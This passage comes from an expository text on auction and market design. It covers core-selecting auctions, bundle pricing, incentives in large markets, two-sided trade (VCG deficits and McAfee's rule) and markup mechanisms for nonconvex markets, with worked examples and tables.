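Their randomized auction does better when k is large. Let ψ be the image's value divided by Φ. If ψ is at most 2, the text ads split half of the image's value. If ψ is higher, the image wins with probability ln ψ / ln ln k, capped at 1, and otherwise the slots stay empty. Because a higher bid raises the image's chance of winning, an image advertiser with a high value has a reason to reveal it, and the auction can charge accordingly. The factor is the larger of 2 and 1.43 ln ln k.

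No truthful auction can improve on a ratio of order ln ln k between core revenue and its own revenue. The proof uses random values, with each of the k text ads' values drawn from 1, ½, …, 1/k and the image's value from H, H/2, H/3, …, 1, where H is about ln k. Any price earns at most 1/k on average from a text ad and at most 1 from the image, so no truthful auction earns more than 2 on average. The core revenue is at least the smaller of the image's value and the text ads' total. That total is usually close to H, so the average of the smaller amount grows like ln H, which is about ln ln k.

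These rates describe enormous markets. For a realistic number of slots, the two auctions' guarantees are nearly the same.

| Number of slots | Factor of the deterministic auction | Factor of the randomized auction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

An advertising platform that wants a simple rule loses little by leaving out the randomness. But both auctions must sometimes sell to ads that VCG would reject. Goel and colleagues prove that a truthful auction that sells only to VCG's winners can't have a factor better than order ln k, so competitive revenue requires some loss of welfare.

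### Keeping core prices and giving up truthfulness

Core-selecting auctions collect bids for bundles, choose the allocation with the highest reported value and charge payments that are in the core if the bids are honest. According to Goel and colleagues, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal and Austria have sold spectrum licences with variations of this design.

Many payments can be in the core, so the seller needs a rule for choosing among them. *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) shows that, of all core-selecting auctions, those that choose the payments with the lowest total give buyers the strongest incentives to bid honestly, and that they match VCG whenever the VCG outcome is in the core. Under this rule, revenue also never falls when a bid rises (Milgrom and Day, 2006, *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions*). Under VCG, by contrast, buyer 3's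 bid for a licence cut revenue from 1 to 0.

When several sets of core payments have the same lowest total, a rule proposed by Day and Cramton picks the one closest to the VCG payments. Suppose buyer 2 bids 10 for licence A, buyer 3 bids 6 for licence B and buyer 1 bids 12 for the pair. Under VCG, buyer 2 would pay 6 and buyer 3 would pay 2, a total of 8. Core payments must total at least 12, so the rule splits the missing 4 equally, and buyer 2 pays 8 and buyer 3 pays 4.

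This rule isn't truthful. If buyer 3 bids 2 instead of 6, the two bids add up to 12, which still wins. The VCG payments become 10 and 2, which are already in the core, so buyer 3 saves 2 and buyer 2 pays 2 more. Each winner would like the other to pay more of the total needed to beat buyer 1.

If the buyers know one another's values, this need not hurt the seller. Suppose the three bids above are the true values, and buyers 2 and 3 bid 8 and 4. Each pays their own bid. A lower bid would lose, and a higher one would only raise the price they pay. The seller earns 12, which is in the core for both the true values and the bids.

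### Do core-selecting auctions work when values are private?

Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, argue that the case for these auctions fails when buyers don't know one another's values. They prove that if buyers' values are independent, any auction whose equilibrium outcome is always in the core for the true values gives everyone exactly what VCG would, even if buyers don't bid truthfully.

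The proof starts from the fact that core outcomes are efficient and losers pay nothing. An auction that always ends in the core must therefore give each buyer, given their own values, the same average utility as VCG. Since a core outcome never gives a buyer more utility than VCG does, the two utilities must be equal practically always. So if the VCG outcome is sometimes outside the core, no auction reliably ends in the core.

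Walrasian equilibria are core outcomes, so the theorem covers them too. An auction can't reliably end at clearing prices that differ from the VCG payments, even if the seller requires only equilibrium bids rather than truthful ones.

Goeree and Lien also work out how much strategic bidding costs in one case. Two local buyers want one licence each and have values between 0 and 1, and a global buyer wants both and has a value between 0 and 2. All values are independent and evenly spread, and the auction uses the rule closest to VCG. The global buyer bids honestly. A local buyer with value v who raises a bid b by a small amount ε turns a loss into a win with probability ε/2, and gains v − b when that happens. The same increase adds ε/2 to the buyer's payment whenever the local buyers win and the global bid is above b, which has a probability of half the other local buyer's average bid. The two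 effects balance when

v − b = half of the other local buyer's average bid.

In equilibrium, each local buyer therefore bids about 0.17 less than their value, or 0 if their value is below 0.17. Although the seller chose this auction to raise revenue and reach the core, its revenue is 91% of VCG's and its outcomes are on average 26% further from the core. Welfare is 98% of VCG's.

Ausubel and Baranov (2020), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, study the same kind of market but let the local buyers' values be correlated. They find that revenue and welfare from core-selecting auctions can improve as the correlation grows, and that outcomes can be closer to the true core than VCG's. Baranov, in *Essays on Package Auctions*, reports that VCG revenue falls as correlation rises. Both effects appear in Goeree and Lien's example if the two local buyers always have the same value.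 Under the balance condition, each then bids two thirds of that value.

| Average revenue | VCG | Core-selecting auction closest to VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Local values independent | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Local values always equal | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The ranking reverses, in this case because VCG earns less. Goeree and Lien accept that strong correlation can favour core-selecting auctions, and their impossibility theorem assumes independent values. Licences for neighbouring regions probably have correlated values, since both depend on how much people will pay for mobile service, so that assumption is doubtful in the main application. But the evidence on either side comes from markets with two items and three buyers, and the revenue differences are under 10%. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, VCG earns nothing. Anyone choosing between the designs has to weigh a modest average difference, which could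 go either way, against the chance of an embarrassing result like that one.

In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) construct core-selecting auctions that use what the seller knows before the sale about limits on the bidders' values.

### Clearing prices for bundles

A seller who wants simple prices can also change what is for sale. In the example where buyer 1 valued the pair at 3 and buyer 2 valued either item at 2, the seller can sell A and B only as a bundle, for 2.5. Buyer 1 buys it, buyer 2 doesn't, and welfare is as high as possible.

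In what Feldman and colleagues call a combinatorial Walrasian equilibrium, the seller divides the items into bundles that nobody may split and sets a price for each. Every buyer gets a favourite selection of bundles at those prices, and bundles may stay unsold. For any buyer values, some such equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare.

1. Start from the best allocation. Tie together the items that each buyer would get, and price each bundle at half its value to that buyer.
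2. Ask any buyer who has nothing to name their favourite selection of bundles, and let them have it.
3. If they name several bundles, merge these permanently into one, priced at the sum. Any buyer who loses a bundle goes back to choosing.
4. If they name a single bundle that someone else holds, raise its price until one of the two no longer wants it.
5. Stop when every buyer has a favourite selection, which may be nothing.

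The proof splits welfare into revenue and the buyers' gains, like the one for posted prices. A bundle stays sold once somebody takes it, and prices never fall, so every original bundle that ends up sold brings in at least half its original value. An original bundle that never sells still costs half its value to the buyer it was meant for. That buyer could have bought it and gained the other half, so their actual choice gives them at least as much. Adding the two parts gives at least half of the best possible welfare.

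Bundling can't always secure more than two thirds of the optimal welfare. Suppose there are three items and three buyers, and buyer i values item i at 1 and the other two items together at 2.1. The best allocation gives item i to buyer i, for a welfare of 3. Buyer 1 prefers item 1 to the other two only if items 2 and 3 together are priced at least 1.1 above item 1, and similar conditions hold for buyers 2 and 3. Adding the three conditions shows that the prices sum to at least 3.3, but buyer i won't pay more than 1 for item i, so they can sum to at most 3. The seller must therefore bundle two items or leave one unsold, and welfare is at most 2.1. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that two thirds is the true limit.

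Bundling still helps, and *On Welfare Approximation and Stable Pricing* (2015) presents its negative results for item prices as a further reason to let sellers bundle items.

An unsold bundle gives the seller a reason to cut its price later, which could disrupt the outcome. Feldman and Lucier (2018), in *Clearing Markets via Bundles*, therefore require every unsold bundle to have a price of zero. If two bundles are never worth more to a buyer apart than together, the seller can still use the best allocation and charge each winner full value, since nobody could gain by buying someone else's bundle as well. In the licence example, both local buyers pay 1 and the seller earns 2. For arbitrary values, the guarantee in *Welfare and Revenue Guarantees for Competitive Bundling Equilibrium* (2014) is far weaker than one half, falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number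 of buyers or items, whichever is smaller.

All of these results assume that the seller knows the buyers' values. The procedure above isn't truthful, because its starting prices depend on the buyers' reports. A lone buyer who values an item at 10 would pay 5 for it after reporting honestly, but 1 after reporting a value of 2.

One truthful way to use bundle prices is to sell all the items as a single bundle in a second-price auction. In the licence example this earns 1, the minimum core revenue, but welfare is 1 instead of 2. If 100 buyers each valued a different item at 1, the auction would achieve only a hundredth of the possible welfare. Posted prices based on a known distribution of buyers' values give buyers no reason to misreport, but their welfare guarantee weakens when items are complements. Feldman and colleagues leave open how much welfare a truthful auction can guarantee using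 bundle prices at which every buyer gets a bundle they most prefer.

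## Does the conflict shrink as the market grows?

Truthful payments and clearing prices differ because one buyer's report can move the price, so the difference should shrink as the number of buyers and items grows. In the earlier example of demand reduction, buyer 1 values two identical units at 10 and 8, and buyer 2 values one at 6. Buyer 1 pays a total of 6 for both units under VCG, but would pay at least 12 at clearing prices. Adding one copy of the market is enough to close the gap between the VCG payment and the lowest clearing prices.

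Now suppose there are four units, two buyers like buyer 1 and two like buyer 2. Each large buyer still gets two units, for a total welfare of 36. Without one of them, the other three buyers would get a total value of 30 instead of 18, so each large buyer pays 12 under VCG, which is also the cost of two units at the lowest clearing price. In the small market, only one of buyer 1's two units would otherwise have gone to someone else, whereas in the doubled market both would.

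Demand reduction also stops being profitable. If a large buyer claims to want only one unit, one small buyer gets the spare unit but the other still gets nothing, so the price stays at 6. The large buyer then gains 4 instead of 6.

### Copying every buyer and item

Gul and Stacchetti prove this for all gross substitutes buyers. If the original market has m items, then with m + 1 or more copies of every buyer and item, each buyer's VCG payment equals the price of their bundle at the lowest clearing prices. (A second copy of an item is worth nothing to a buyer who already has one.)

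To see why, suppose a winner leaves. The seller can give each item in the winner's bundle, as an extra copy, to a different copy of the market, leaving out the winner's own. With gross substitutes, as with unit demand, an extra copy of an item raises welfare by exactly its lowest clearing price, so the other buyers gain at least the price of the bundle. Their gain is the winner's VCG payment, which is never more than the clearing price, so the two are equal. The bundle has at most m items, so m + 1 copies of the market are enough, counting the winner's own. In a single market, all the extra items would go to the same few buyers, and each would add less than the one before.

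Fewer copies are often enough. In Gul and Stacchetti's earlier example of three identical units, revenue was 12 under VCG and 24 at clearing prices. With two copies of that market, both revenues are 48.

VCG payments also limit how much a buyer can gain by lying when the seller charges clearing prices. A buyer who wins a bundle by lying still pays at least the VCG payment for it, because at clearing prices no other buyer can prefer a different bundle to their own. Lying therefore leaves the buyer no better off than honesty would under VCG. So the gain from lying is at most the clearing price of the buyer's honest bundle minus its VCG payment. This limit is 6 in the original market, where demand reduction gains 4, and zero once the market has doubled.

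This is weaker than truthfulness for two reasons. First, it holds only if the seller charges the lowest clearing prices. At the highest clearing price, which is 8, a large buyer can claim a second unit is worth only 6.01 and bring the price down to 6.01, however many copies of the market there are. Second, honesty is a best choice only if the others are honest. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and all 1,000 large buyers claim to want one unit. Then there are 2,000 bids for 2,000 units, and the lowest clearing price is 0. A large buyer who asked for a second unit would push the price back up to 6 and gain 6 instead of 10, so no large buyer has a reason to stop lying.

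### When one buyer can still move the price

Real markets don't grow by exact copying, so more general conditions are needed. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) show that a consumer can generally gain by misstating demand, given what the others report, but that the largest possible gain can go to zero as the number of consumers grows. One sufficient condition is that the growing market approaches a limit at which clearing prices vary continuously with demand.

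*Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) gives an example that breaks the condition. A million buyers compete for a million units of a divisible good. All but one want a single unit and value it at 1. The last buyer demands 2 − p units at price p. If everyone is honest, the price is 1 and the last buyer gets one unit, worth 1.5 to them, for a gain of 0.5. If the last buyer claims to want one unit and to value it at almost nothing, the price falls to almost nothing and their gain rises to nearly 1.5. The number of other buyers makes no difference, because they all want exactly one unit at any price between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in total demand can move the price across that whole range.

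The conflict nearly disappears in large markets when buyers' values vary. If every buyer wants one unit and their values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, one buyer can move the price only between two neighbouring values of the other buyers. These values are on average 0.01 apart with 100 buyers and 0.001 apart with 1,000.

Watt's general condition, strong monotonicity, requires the average buyer's demand to change at least in proportion to any change in price. For indivisible items, it is enough that the chance that a buyer's demand differs between two prices grows at least in proportion to the distance between them. If buyers are drawn at random from a population that meets this condition, the gain from lying very probably shrinks at a rate close to 1/N, where N is the number of buyers.

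### Envy as a test for large markets

In a very large market, one buyer's false bid changes almost nothing except how the auction treats that buyer. A buyer who copies another's bid therefore gets roughly what the other gets, and gains only if they would have envied the other after bidding truthfully. So envy-freeness and truthfulness become nearly the same requirement.

Jackson and Kremer (2007) show in *Envy-freeness and implementation in large economies* that envy must vanish in the limit if a mechanism is to reach its intended outcomes approximately and robustly in large economies. Vanishing envy is also sufficient when the mechanism can exclude people from what others receive, as with private goods. An auction in which winners pay their own bids does not meet this condition at any market size, because a winner who paid 10 envies one who paid 7. In a large market, buyers can also easily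 predict how low a winning bid can be.

VCG can create envy in a small market but not in a larger version of it. In the earlier example of unequal capacities, buyer 1 paid 1 for A and envied buyer 2, who got B for free. If there are two copies of each buyer and item, and no buyer wants two copies of the same item, VCG charges 1 for every item and no buyer envies another.

Watt summarises a 2019 theorem by Azevedo and Budish that any envy-free mechanism that treats buyers alike apart from their reports is "strategy-proof in the large". If the other buyers' reports are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every type a positive probability, a buyer's average gain from lying goes to zero as the number of buyers N grows, at a rate close to 1/√N. The theorem assumes a finite number of types.

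To see the effect of averaging, suppose a seller has 51 units and charges the lowest clearing price. One buyer values a first unit at 10 and a second at 8. Each of 99 others wants one unit and values it at 6 or 1 with equal probability. The buyer who wants two units considers claiming to want only one.

| Others who value a unit at 6 | Probability | Gain from honesty | Gain from claiming to want one unit |
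|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 50% | 16 | 9 |
| Exactly 50 | 8% | 6 | 9 |
| 51 or more | 42% | 6 | 4 |

The lie helps in only one case in twelve, and on average the buyer loses about 4 by lying. With 9,999 others and 5,001 units, the probability of that case falls to 0.8%. But a buyer in the smaller market who knew that exactly 50 of the others valued a unit at 6 would still lie, whereas in a truthful auction, knowing the others' values would never give a buyer a reason to lie.

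### Bundles without prices

The argument from envy works without money. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) applies it to goods that nobody pays for, such as places on university courses, where each person receives a bundle by lottery.

Lotteries over bundles can be impossible to carry out together even if they balance on average. Suppose two students share rooms A and B for four years. One is equally likely to get A every year or B every year, and the other is equally likely to get the sequence ABAB or BABA. Each room has one occupant on average in every year, but every combination of outcomes puts both students in the same room in two of the years. Echenique and colleagues therefore choose a single lottery over complete assignments.

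1. The designer describes a reference population, with the share of each type of person and the resources per head, and finds an efficient assignment for it in which nobody envies anybody else's lottery. This assignment maximises some weighted sum of utilities.
2. When the real reports arrive, the designer finds the feasible lotteries that maximise the same weighted sum for them.
3. Among these, the designer picks the one closest to the reference assignment.

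The result is always efficient for the reported preferences. Envy and the gain from lying are both at most C(e + 1/N), where N is the number of people, e is the distance between the real population and the reference one, and C is a constant independent of N. If the real population is a random sample from the reference one, e typically shrinks like 1/√N, so it takes four times as many people to halve the bound. If each person gets one object and the real population matches the reference exactly, there is no envy, and the gain from lying shrinks like 1/N.

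This guarantee holds for every set of reports close enough to the reference population, not only on average over random reports. But the designer must know the reference population in advance, which Azevedo and Budish don't require. Echenique and colleagues don't calculate C for any actual school or university, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 500 students are enough.

### Markets with many sellers

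So far the seller has had no private information. In many markets, several sellers each know the lowest price they would accept, and a truthful mechanism must give them a reason to reveal it too. The welfare benchmark is the total gain from trade at clearing prices.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 1, and three sellers each own one unit and will sell it for at least 1, 7 and 20. The total gain is largest when the first two sellers sell to the first two buyers, which yields 18 − 8 = 10. Any price from 7 to 8 clears the market.

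VCG charges each of these buyers 7, the lowest clearing price. Without the first buyer, for example, the others would gain 7 by trading one unit, not counting payments. With the first buyer present they gain 0, so the first buyer pays the difference. By the same calculation, each of the two sellers receives 8, the highest clearing price. The market operator therefore pays out 16 and collects 14, a deficit of 2.

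Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022) prove in *When Walras meets Vickrey* that this always happens if every trader owns at most one item and wants at most one. For identical units, the VCG deficit is the number of units traded times the difference between the highest and lowest clearing prices. For different items, with each trader either a buyer or a seller, it is the sum of these differences over the items traded. The operator can get the same outcome by computing all the clearing price lists and the best allocation from the reports, then letting each trader choose which list to trade at. In the example, the buyers choose 7 and the sellers choose 8.

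If traders want or own several items, the deficit is at least this large, provided clearing prices exist. In the market that opened this section, suppose the seller of the two units must also reveal its value for them, which is zero. The clearing prices run from 6 to 8, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. VCG collects 6 from buyer 1 and pays the seller 18, because the buyers would have nothing without the seller. The deficit is therefore 12.

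Under mild assumptions about the range of possible values, VCG has the smallest deficit of all truthful and efficient mechanisms in which nobody loses by taking part. So whenever clearing prices exist, none of these mechanisms earns a surplus.

One of the two ways to avoid the deficit is to have a single clearing price, which is more likely if the same people can buy or sell. Suppose three traders each own one unit, want up to two, and value each unit at 10, 6 and 1 respectively. The only clearing price is 6, where the middle trader is indifferent between buying and selling. Under VCG, the first trader buys a unit for 6 and the third sells one for 6, so the deficit is zero.

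In the other case, no clearing prices exist. Suppose three traders each own one unit. A single unit is worth nothing to any of them, and two units are worth 10 to the first trader, 8 to the second and 5 to the third. VCG gives the first trader two units, charges that trader 8 and pays the other two nothing, so the operator earns 8. Delacrétaz and colleagues leave open what happens in general when clearing prices don't exist.

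### Giving up one trade

An operator who can't fund a deficit can give up some trade instead. Preston McAfee proposed the best-known rule for doing this in 1992. Let k be the number of units traded in the efficient outcome, which is two in the example.

1. Take the average of the best buyer and the best seller who would not trade. Here they are the buyer with value 1 and the seller with value 20, so the average is 10.5.
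2. If all k buyers and all k sellers accept that price, they trade at it.
3. Otherwise, drop the buyer and seller with the least to gain from trade. The remaining buyers pay the value of the dropped buyer, and the remaining sellers receive the value of the dropped seller.

The buyer with value 8 won't pay 10.5, so one trade drops out, and the first buyer pays 8 while the first seller receives 7.

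| | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Units traded | Total gain | Operator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing price of 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| VCG | 7 | 8 | 2 | 10 | −2 |
| McAfee's rule | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1 |

The total gain is 9, of which the buyer gets 2, the seller 6 and the operator 1. McAfee's rule is truthful because the prices come from people who don't trade, so nobody who trades can improve their own price. Nobody is envious either, because the dropped buyer is indifferent to buying at 8 and the dropped seller is indifferent to selling at 7. If the third buyer's value were 6 and the third seller's 9, their average would be 7.50, both trades would go ahead, and the rule would match the clearing outcome.

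The trade that drops out is the least valuable, so the loss is at most 1/k of the total gain. VCG's deficit also shrinks relative to the total gain. Suppose there are N buyers who each want one unit and N sellers who each have one, and all values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average, N/2 units trade and the highest and lowest clearing prices differ by 1/(2N + 1).

| Buyers, and the same number of sellers | Average gain from trade | Average VCG deficit | Deficit as a share of the gain |
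|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 100 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 1% |

The deficit never disappears. It levels off at about a quarter while the gains from trade keep growing.

### Nearly clearing prices for indivisible goods

When goods are complements or sellers have fixed costs, clearing prices may not exist, but growth helps here too. In the earlier example, one buyer values only a pair of items, at 3, and another values either item at 2. With two copies of each buyer and item, a price of 1.50 per item clears the market. Both single-item buyers buy, as does one of the two pair buyers, who are indifferent at that price. With any odd number of copies, one item is left over at that price and the welfare loss is 1. That is a third of the best possible welfare with one copy, but only 1/3,503 of it with 1,001 copies.

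Milgrom and Watt (2025), in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, prove a version of the first welfare theorem for such cases. For any allocation and any prices, the welfare lost is at most the value of the unsold goods at those prices plus the rationing loss, which is the total gain if everybody instead got their favourite bundle at those prices. The proof repeats the one for the first welfare theorem but keeps track of both amounts instead of assuming they are zero. In the example, the unsold item costs 1.50 and nobody is rationed, so the bound is 1.50 and the actual loss is 1.

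The theorem also covers the bookseller in the first section, who sold one copy at 10 and kept the copy that the other buyer valued at 1. The prices in the theorem need not be the prices that anyone pays, so we can use a price of 1 instead of 10. This lowers the bound from 10 to 1, which is exactly the value lost by keeping the second copy.

If goods cost money to produce, someone has to pay for the unsold ones. Milgrom and Watt have buyers pay prices a fixed percentage above those sellers receive. In their markup equilibrium, everyone gets a favourite bundle at the prices they face, at least as much is produced as consumed, and buyers' total payments are at least what sellers receive. If market-clearing prices exist, the smallest possible markup is zero.

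Suppose plenty of factories can each make up to 100 units for a fixed cost of 400, and each household wants one unit and values it at 10. Each factory makes nothing at a price below 4, makes 100 units at a price above 4, and is indifferent between the two at exactly 4. No price clears the market unless the number of households is a multiple of 100.

| | 110 households | 10,010 households |
|---|---|---|
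| Factories that produce | 2 | 101 |
| Unsold units | 90 | 90 |
| Price that households pay | 7.27 | 4.04 |
| Markup | 82% | 0.9% |
| Welfare | 300 | 59,700 |
| Best possible welfare | 600 | 60,000 |

In both markets it would be best to close one factory and leave ten households without a unit, but those households would envy the rest. The welfare loss is 300 in each market, within the bound of 90 × 4 = 360. This is half of the welfare in the small market and 0.5% in the large one.

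Finding the smallest markup is hard with many goods, so Milgrom and Watt propose an easier calculation. It treats all fixed costs and jumps in demand as if they were smooth, adds a reserve of each good to cover rounding, and searches for a small markup that pays for the reserve. The markup and the percentage loss of welfare both shrink in proportion to 1/N under four assumptions. These are that the proportions of buyers and sellers stabilize as the market grows, each participant's indivisibility stays bounded, total gains grow at least in proportion to the number of participants, and prices stay within fixed bounds.

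The mechanism isn't truthful, but it is envy-free on each side of the market, so Azevedo and Budish's theorem applies. If demand and supply are strongly monotone, the gain from lying very probably shrinks at a rate close to 1/N, even for a participant who knows all the other reports. Milgrom and Watt contrast this with some electricity markets, which pay "uplift" to power stations whose fixed costs the price doesn't cover, giving the stations a reason to exaggerate those costs. They report that in a 2024 test by Ahunbay and co-authors on models of European electricity markets, the markup method was considerably faster than a standard method with uplift and lost only a little welfare, while uplift left large budget shortfalls. The test assumed honest reports, so it didn't measure the effect of exaggerated costs.

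### How thin is too thin?

None of these theorems specifies how many buyers are enough, and the number of buyers matters less than whether other people's values lie close to the price, both above and below it. One of Watt's million buyers can still set the price, while the three traders who could each buy or sell have a single clearing price and no deficit.

When buyers have gross substitutes valuations, the seller can check how large the conflict is from the bids by comparing each buyer's payment at the lowest clearing prices with their VCG payment. The difference is the most that buyer could gain by lying, given the other bids. If it is small for every buyer, charging the lowest clearing prices gives them little reason to lie. The test is less reliable if buyers have already reduced their demand, because the bids then understate what they really want.

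A sale of ten different spectrum licences to five firms is thin by any of these standards. Gul and Stacchetti's theorem would require eleven copies of each licence and each firm, or 110 licences and 55 firms, but each real licence is unique. In a two-sided market where only one trade is worthwhile, McAfee's rule may drop that trade and lose the whole gain from trade.

Growth doesn't help every kind of truthful auction. The limits in this section apply to markets that stabilize as they grow, but a prior-free guarantee must also hold for the worst list of values. For example, Goldberg and Hartline's lower bound for truthful single-price auctions gets worse as the number of buyers rises.
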